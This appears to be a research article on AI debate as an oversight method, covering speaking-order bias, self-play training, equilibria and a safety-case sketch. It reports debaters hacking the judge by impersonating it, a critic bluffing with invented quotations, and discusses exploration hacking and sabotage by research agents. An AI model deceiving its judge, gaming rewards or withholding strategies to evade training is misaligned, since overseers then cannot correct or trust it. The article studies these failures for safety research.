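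Simultaneous statements remove the advantage of hearing the opponent first, but they don't give an honest debater time to answer everything. In the example with two objections to Bali, Alice lost because she had to choose first. If she and Bob choose at the same moment, the best either can do is toss a coin, and Alice wins half the time. That is fair to the two debaters, but Alice was telling the truth and should have won every time.

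Simultaneous statements also make a debate harder to follow. Michael and colleagues had both sides open at once so that neither could frame the dispute and a dishonest debater couldn't build a story around the honest opening. They then had the debaters take turns to keep the argument on a single thread. One statement still has to appear first on the page, so a judge's position bias needs a separate remedy.

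### Playing both orders

When debaters write their statements simultaneously, researchers can swap the printed order without needing new statements, but this addresses only position bias. When debaters take turns, researchers have to run a second debate with the speaking order reversed, because a rebuttal makes no sense before the claim it answers. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could read both debates and decide which debater did better overall, though this doubles the reading.

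Kenton and colleagues reran their debates with the speaking order reversed and found no significant change in average accuracy, only slightly less variation. They recommend choosing the order at random instead of running both. This is sensible for estimating an average, but it loses information about individual questions. If the last speaker wins both debates, the result is a draw, and the judge learns that the order decided that question.

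The digit game gives an idea of how much that would help. With perfect play, the honest side wins in both orders on every image it wins when going first, and the liar wins in both orders on every image the honest side loses when going second.

| Game | Honest side wins both | Last mover wins both | Liar wins both | Accuracy without the draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels, named lie | 87.4% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 90.1% |
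| 4 pixels, named lie | 83.8% | 2.9% | 13.3% | 86.3% |
| 6 pixels, no named lie | 67.4% | 14.1% | 18.5% | 78.5% |
| 4 pixels, no named lie | 51.0% | 17.4% | 31.6% | 61.7% |

Excluding draws improves accuracy by one to four points. The liar still wins most of the same debates when the speaking order is reversed, so a judge who gives the same answer in both orders may well be wrong. Naming the lie in advance helps far more than running the debate in both orders.

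A judge's scores can reveal order effects too small to change the winner. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025), which uses debates between language models to identify misinformation, reverses the order of the speakers on 100 real and 100 fake news items and measures how far the judge's score moves on a 35-point scale. It treats a shift of up to five points as strong consistency. But a four-point shift might still matter in training, even if it changed no winners, because a debater could learn to exploit it.

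### A points handicap

A handicap like the 6.5 points that the second player gets in Go could help whichever position turns out to be weaker, if the judge gives scores or probabilities instead of naming a winner. Irving and colleagues were unsure how to ask people for such scores, but the judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues reported probabilities after each round. Irving and colleagues add that win-or-lose verdicts could also work if they are noisy enough, because a small advantage would then slightly raise the chance of winning.

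If debaters are equally good and the closing speaker ends up with an average probability of 60%, the handicap would require the closing speaker to get above 60% to win. This makes the two positions equal on average, but it applies the same correction to every question. In the digit game with a named lie, speaking order decided the verdict on only about 3% of images. On the rest, a handicap could only turn right verdicts into wrong ones or correct a mistake by accident. The legal experiment suggests the same problem, because reversing the parties changed some verdicts in ways that no constant preference explains.

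The size of the handicap would also need regular updating, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured the closing side by very different amounts on the same debates, and other judges favoured the first position. A handicap set for one judge could bias a newer judge's decisions in the opposite direction.

### Watching for late swings

Irving and colleagues proposed asking for the judge's opinion after every statement, which directly tests whether the last word still decides the outcome. This test needs no second debate and works for any speaking order.

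*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes an order effect that faded as the discussion went on. Language models played a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent, who discussed political topics in all six possible speaking orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, the order had a significant effect on the agents' expressed attitudes. They leaned right in the early rounds if the Republican opened, and left if the Democrat did. By the concluding remarks, it made little difference whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first. The study measured the debaters' own attitudes, so it doesn't show that the effect would fade in the same way for a judge.

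More rounds don't always help a weak judge reach the right answer. When Khan and colleagues extended their debates to as many as six rounds, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged less accurately after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same. A stable verdict can also be wrong, because a judge's blind spots may prevent any rebuttal from convincing it that a lie is false.

A late change in the judge's view is still worth acting on, because the debate can continue. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least two rounds in every debate, and at least one more round whenever the judge changes sides. Their judges lost a small number of points for each extra round, which probably encouraged some of them to stop too soon. The extra round lets the side that has just lost the judge's support reply. If the reply changes the judge's mind again, another round is required, and a debate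 in which this keeps happening should end without a winner.

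## What trained debaters learn

A language model can't try 10,000 continuations on the judge before each statement, the way the programs in the digit game did. It may reason privately, but then it writes a single reply. It has to learn about the rest of the game tree from debates it plays during training.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment applied backward induction to debates between language models, using a small sample of each game tree. For every question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model scored the finished debates. The researchers then worked back from the rebuttals to the solutions, at each turn favouring the statements that did best for the debater speaking. This took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost about $500 per question. Adding a fourth statement, with 20 options after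 each rebuttal, would take another million calls.

Self-play replaces this enumeration with practice. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, train one model to play both sides, roughly like this:

1. Pick a turn at random and have the model write everything before it once.
2. At the chosen turn, have the model write several alternative statements.
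3. Play each version out to the end and let the judge score it.
4. Adjust the model so that the statements with better scores become more likely.

Backward induction values a statement by the best possible reply to it, while self-play values it by the replies the opponent currently makes. For example, backward induction values Alice's objection that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali at −1, because Bob can mention the expedited service. Early in training, Bob may think of this reply in only 10% of debates. The objection then earns Alice 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average, so she learns to use it more. Once Bob finds the reply in 60% of debates, the objection earns −0.2 on average and she starts to drop it. If Bob never writes the reply, training can't reward it, and Alice keeps winning with the objection.

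Irving and colleagues see an advantage in this arrangement, because each debater faces an opponent of about its own strength and the task gets harder as both improve. However, the game-playing program AlphaZero, one of their main precedents, also searched the game tree during training, unlike the debaters in the training experiments described below.

### Forgetting how to expose a lie

Training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium, so it matters whether debaters near equilibrium stay honest. Irving and colleagues expected this to depend on the judge, especially on how much credit the judge gives for a better argument and how much for pointing out a flaw.

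They also worried that training could cycle between honesty and lying. Both debaters would learn to be honest and to point out flaws, then forget how to expose lies because neither lied any more. One of them could then win for a while by going back to lying.

A small game shows why the reward may not prevent this. The table gives Alice's points, and Bob gets the negative.

| | Bob can expose lies | Bob has forgotten how |
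|---|---|---|
| Alice tells the truth | 0 | 0 |
| Alice lies | −1 | +1 |

If Bob exposes a share *e* of lies, Alice scores 1 − 2*e* on average by lying, so honesty is her best choice as long as he catches at least half of them. But while she is honest, his ability to expose lies gains him nothing. Even if she lies in 1% of debates, that ability is worth only 0.02 points per debate to him. The share of lies he can catch may therefore drift below half with almost no effect on his score, and lying then becomes her better choice.

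Backward induction avoids this problem because it works out a reply to every statement, even those nobody makes. In training, Bob could practise against a pool of opponents saved at earlier stages, some of whom still lie. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo used such a pool, and later versions managed without one. Irving and colleagues warn, however, that a pool may not work. They also suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a network computes while producing a statement. This would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, although Bob would still have to convince the judge.

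### When there are too many strategies to list

Learning theory shows that if two players repeat a zero-sum game and both bring their average regret close to zero, the mix of strategies that each has used over time does come close to an equilibrium. A player's regret is the extra reward that the player would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout, against the same opponents.

Standard methods for doing this must consider every strategy. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where players choose among *N* = 2<sup>n</sup> statements, where *n* may be in the hundreds or thousands. It assumes that each player has an oracle, a procedure that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far.

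An exact oracle isn't enough in general, because a player who always makes the best reply to the past is predictable, like a rock-paper-scissors player who always picks whatever would have won the earlier rounds. A smooth oracle adds random noise to the score of each option before choosing the highest. With a smooth oracle, the Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader algorithm keeps total regret over *T* games to about √(*T* ln *N*). If *N* = 2<sup>1000</sup>, then ln *N* is 693 and, ignoring constants, the average regret falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 games, where each game is scored from 0 to 1.

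This is encouraging about the number of games, but the theorem counts each call to the oracle as one step, however much computation the call takes. In a debate, the oracle has to find the best argument, which is the hard part. In the dispute over RSA-2048, it would have to work out which half contains the factor.

The bound is also much less useful when debaters take turns. A strategy for the second speaker must include a reply to every possible opening, so with 1,024 possible statements there are 1,024<sup>1,024</sup> strategies, and ln *N* is about 7,100. With 2<sup>1000</sup> statements, ln *N* is itself more than 2<sup>1000</sup>. A learner would have to apply what it learned in one position to others, which neural networks often do but the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also applies only to the mix of all strategies used so far, so the latest version of the model could still be cycling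 through strategies.

Chen and colleagues also tested noise in debates between copies of GPT-3.5. The noise made the judge more accurate, but they didn't train the debaters.

### The equilibrium that a safety case needs

UK AISI has sketched what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. The example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The argument rests on four claims:

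1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small during deployment, because training continues.
4. Causing serious harm would take many bad actions, so a small share of errors is tolerable.

The equilibrium here is between policies, meaning how each model behaves across all debates. Neither debater could gain much on average by switching policies. A developer would need to show that practical models can carry out such policies, that training has converged, and that it has converged to this equilibrium.

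A reward curve that has levelled off is evidence that training has settled, but it would also level off if Bob had never thought of the expedited passport service.

A capable model might also avoid a good reply on purpose. In exploration hacking, a model doesn't try a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. If its opponent is a copy of the same model, the opponent may avoid that argument too. A better judge wouldn't help, because the judge can't reward an argument that neither debater makes.

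UK AISI therefore asks for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up much reward. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward doesn't fall much, this is some evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking. Another is to draw many answers from a trusted model and measure how much reward the extra exploration finds.

Nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind. UK AISI thinks exploration hacking is the main obstacle, but calls this view "mostly a hunch", since training could also get stuck at a poor solution without the model intending it. Its evidence that training can find the equilibrium in a reasonable time is also weak. Computers can quickly solve Stackelberg games whose strategies fit in a table, but debate strategies don't fit in one.

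### Training prover-estimator debate with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play prover-estimator debate, the example used in the safety case sketch. They took questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long, and each debate was about whether a particular answer was correct. Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator, started as identical copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, and then trained separately. Two stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge.

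Training lasted up to 100 iterations. Bob trained every iteration to reduce his Brier score, the squared difference between the probability he gave and the truth (1 or 0). Alice trained by reinforcement learning every fifth iteration. She earned reward for finding sub-claims that Bob had misjudged and for breaking claims down in ways that led to correct final answers. A penalty limited how far she moved from the original model.

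Neither debater learned much. Bob's Brier score kept fluctuating and his accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Guan and Hou also trained models with three and eight billion parameters, with similar results. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Bob rated every sub-claim near 50%, which is sensible under the Brier score if a model can't tell which claims are true.

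Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't carry over to models trained by gradient descent, and that insufficient scale isn't the only cause of the failure. It is hard to draw either conclusion from these runs.

 

Alice trained only once every five iterations, so she had at most 20 updates, or 24 in the 120-iteration run with the eight-billion-parameter model. Since she barely changed, she can't have converged on a bad strategy. Guan and Hou say a frozen Alice would probably have done much the same, and they list model size among their limitations. Two somewhat larger models also failed, but all three may have been too weak for the task, so scale could still be the cause.

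Their rewards also differ from those of the protocol:

| | Protocol | Guan and Hou |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's reward | The negative of Alice's | Brier score against the stronger models' labels |
| Check on earlier probabilities | Whether they contradict each other | Whether they match the labels |
| Alice's reward | Bets that Bob's probabilities are too high or too low | Bob's errors, plus credit for correct final answers |

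This setup isn't the zero-sum game in the theorem, so its failure is weak evidence about that game's equilibrium. Bob also had an easier task than in the protocol because he trained directly on labels. When he still didn't improve, the more likely causes were weak models, incoherent sub-claims and unreliable labels. Guan and Hou took majority votes over repeated checks to reflect the protocol's stability requirement. This makes the labels more consistent but doesn't make Alice's conclusion less sensitive to errors in her sub-claims.

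Their plan for future work fits this explanation. They would first make sure the labels are reliable, then train Bob on a cleaned-up set of sub-claims, and only later train both debaters together. Ability also mattered in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which tested debate without training. Debate helped only in the three most capable of the five pairings of debater and judge.

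### Training against a weaker judge

The earlier paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports the first clear, though modest, increase in judge accuracy from training debaters. A 2023 attempt had found no significant increase. The 2024 experiment also used QuALITY, with a judge who couldn't read the passage. Each debater had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, so the experiment shows that trained debaters can inform a judge, but not that training leads them to choose true answers.

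In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters. As Alice, it solved competition-style mathematics problems, choosing its own answers, and as Bob, it wrote a critique of each solution. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout and gave eight verdicts on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in Alice's favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

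When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob in the game, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

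| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues note that their statistics overstate its certainty. It matters more that performance stayed near its peak, because on questions without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training.

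The researchers also matched debaters from different stages of training against each other. Bob improved for roughly the first 25% of training and Alice for the first 40%. After that, the results were fairly stable, with no clear sign of cycles. But each debater faced opponents from only 5% earlier or later in training, so this test could miss a slow cycle. Stable play could also be a local equilibrium in which both debaters overlook the same arguments. Alice's continued mistakes may have helped prevent cycles. About a quarter of her answers were wrong even at her peak, which gave Bob regular practice at finding real errors.

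Training did not make Bob honest. He often conceded early on but rarely did by the end, although his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He gains whenever the judge rejects Alice's solution, even if it is correct, whereas in the 2018 game both debaters can defend the same answer. Some of his late critiques pointed out steps Alice had skipped, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem.

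Training on the reward also brought Alice's peak accuracy back to about the usual level after the researchers instructed her to give wrong answers. This is reassuring about bad prompts, but it doesn't address exploration hacking, because the prompt didn't include an instruction to resist training.

### The last word in training

Bob speaks last in this protocol. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues blame the judge's preference for long texts, and they think debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain subtle errors. Speaking last may have helped him too, since Alice couldn't point out that a long critique was empty.

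In another version, Alice could reply to the critique. With the usual judge, this made no difference. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. When Bob had the last word, he bluffed, often inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easy to sway. When Alice could reply, the verdicts were more accurate, and Alice was nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate with the usual judge.

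The improvement from letting Alice reply suggests that her replies contained real information, even though they were also full of capital letters and accusations. If the last word had simply decided the winner, letting her reply would have replaced wrongly rejected solutions with wrongly accepted ones. But the comparison changes both the number of statements and the last speaker, so it can't separate the two effects.

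It is less clear whether Bob needs to train at all. In Arcadia Alignment's sampled trees, picking the solutions that the judge liked best made answers to programming problems less accurate. Adding an ordinary critique fixed this, and picking the most damaging critiques brought no significant further gain. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, using a critic that didn't train alongside Alice worked no better than using no critic.

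Both findings could be right. Arcadia Alignment chose separately for each question, from a limited number of solutions. Over a long training run, Alice can discover tricks that work on many questions, and a fixed Bob never learns to counter them.

The judge limits Bob's training. Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob using the correct answers. He learned to tell her right solutions from her wrong ones accurately. When his reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.
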